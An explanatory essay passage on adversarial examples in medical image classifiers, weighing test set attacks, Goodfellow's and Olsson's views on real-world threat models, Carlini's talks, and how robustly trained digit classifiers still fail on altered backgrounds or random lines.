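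The sum also assumes that attackers don't react. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which someone submits an unaltered image and hopes that the model gets it wrong. A defence that lowers ordinary accuracy makes this attack easier. Suppose a dermatologist photographs five patients with harmless moles, and the classifier is wrong about such moles as often as about other images. The chance that it reports at least one melanoma is 38% without the defence (1 − 0.91⁵) and 50% with it (1 − 0.87⁵).

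Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper with Gilmer, disagreed with his colleagues about this. He thought the number of errors mattered less for security than whether an attacker could find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. On that view, it may be worth accepting a few extra random errors to remove a predictable one. This argument is more convincing for an attacker who needs a particular image misclassified, such as a saboteur, than for a dermatologist who can choose among hundreds of patients.

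### A research problem and a threat

In March 2019, the same month as the *Science* article, Catherine Olsson published *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, an essay about why anyone should care about adversarial examples. Olsson distinguishes problems that researchers can't yet solve from dangers that someone faces in practice. She writes that experts usually know the difference, but journalists and policymakers often miss it. An invisible perturbation can be an excellent research problem even if no criminal would bother with one. Finlayson linked to the essay in his FAQ and said that it made many of his points with more nuance.

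The security researcher Nicholas Carlini makes the same distinction in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. His example is a picture of a cat that a model labels as guacamole. He says this is "not a real threat", but that it shows how easy it is to make models fail in settings that do matter. In slides from a few years earlier, Carlini (2021) urged researchers to move on to real systems, such as ad blockers, with realistic attackers.

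Even a hospital that doesn't expect an attack has reason to keep a doctor involved or to test the software on unusual images, because a model can fail on a scan that looks unchanged.

Solving the narrow version of the problem may not be enough, though. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the best defended classifier of handwritten digits, which Mądry's group had trained to resist small changes to each pixel. When they altered only the background and left the digit readable, the model got every image wrong. When they drew lines at random across an image, they typically needed only six attempts to cause an error. Chest X-rays often have tubes, wires and printed labels across them, so a model that resists invisible noise but fails on a stray line could still make dangerous mistakes without any attacker.
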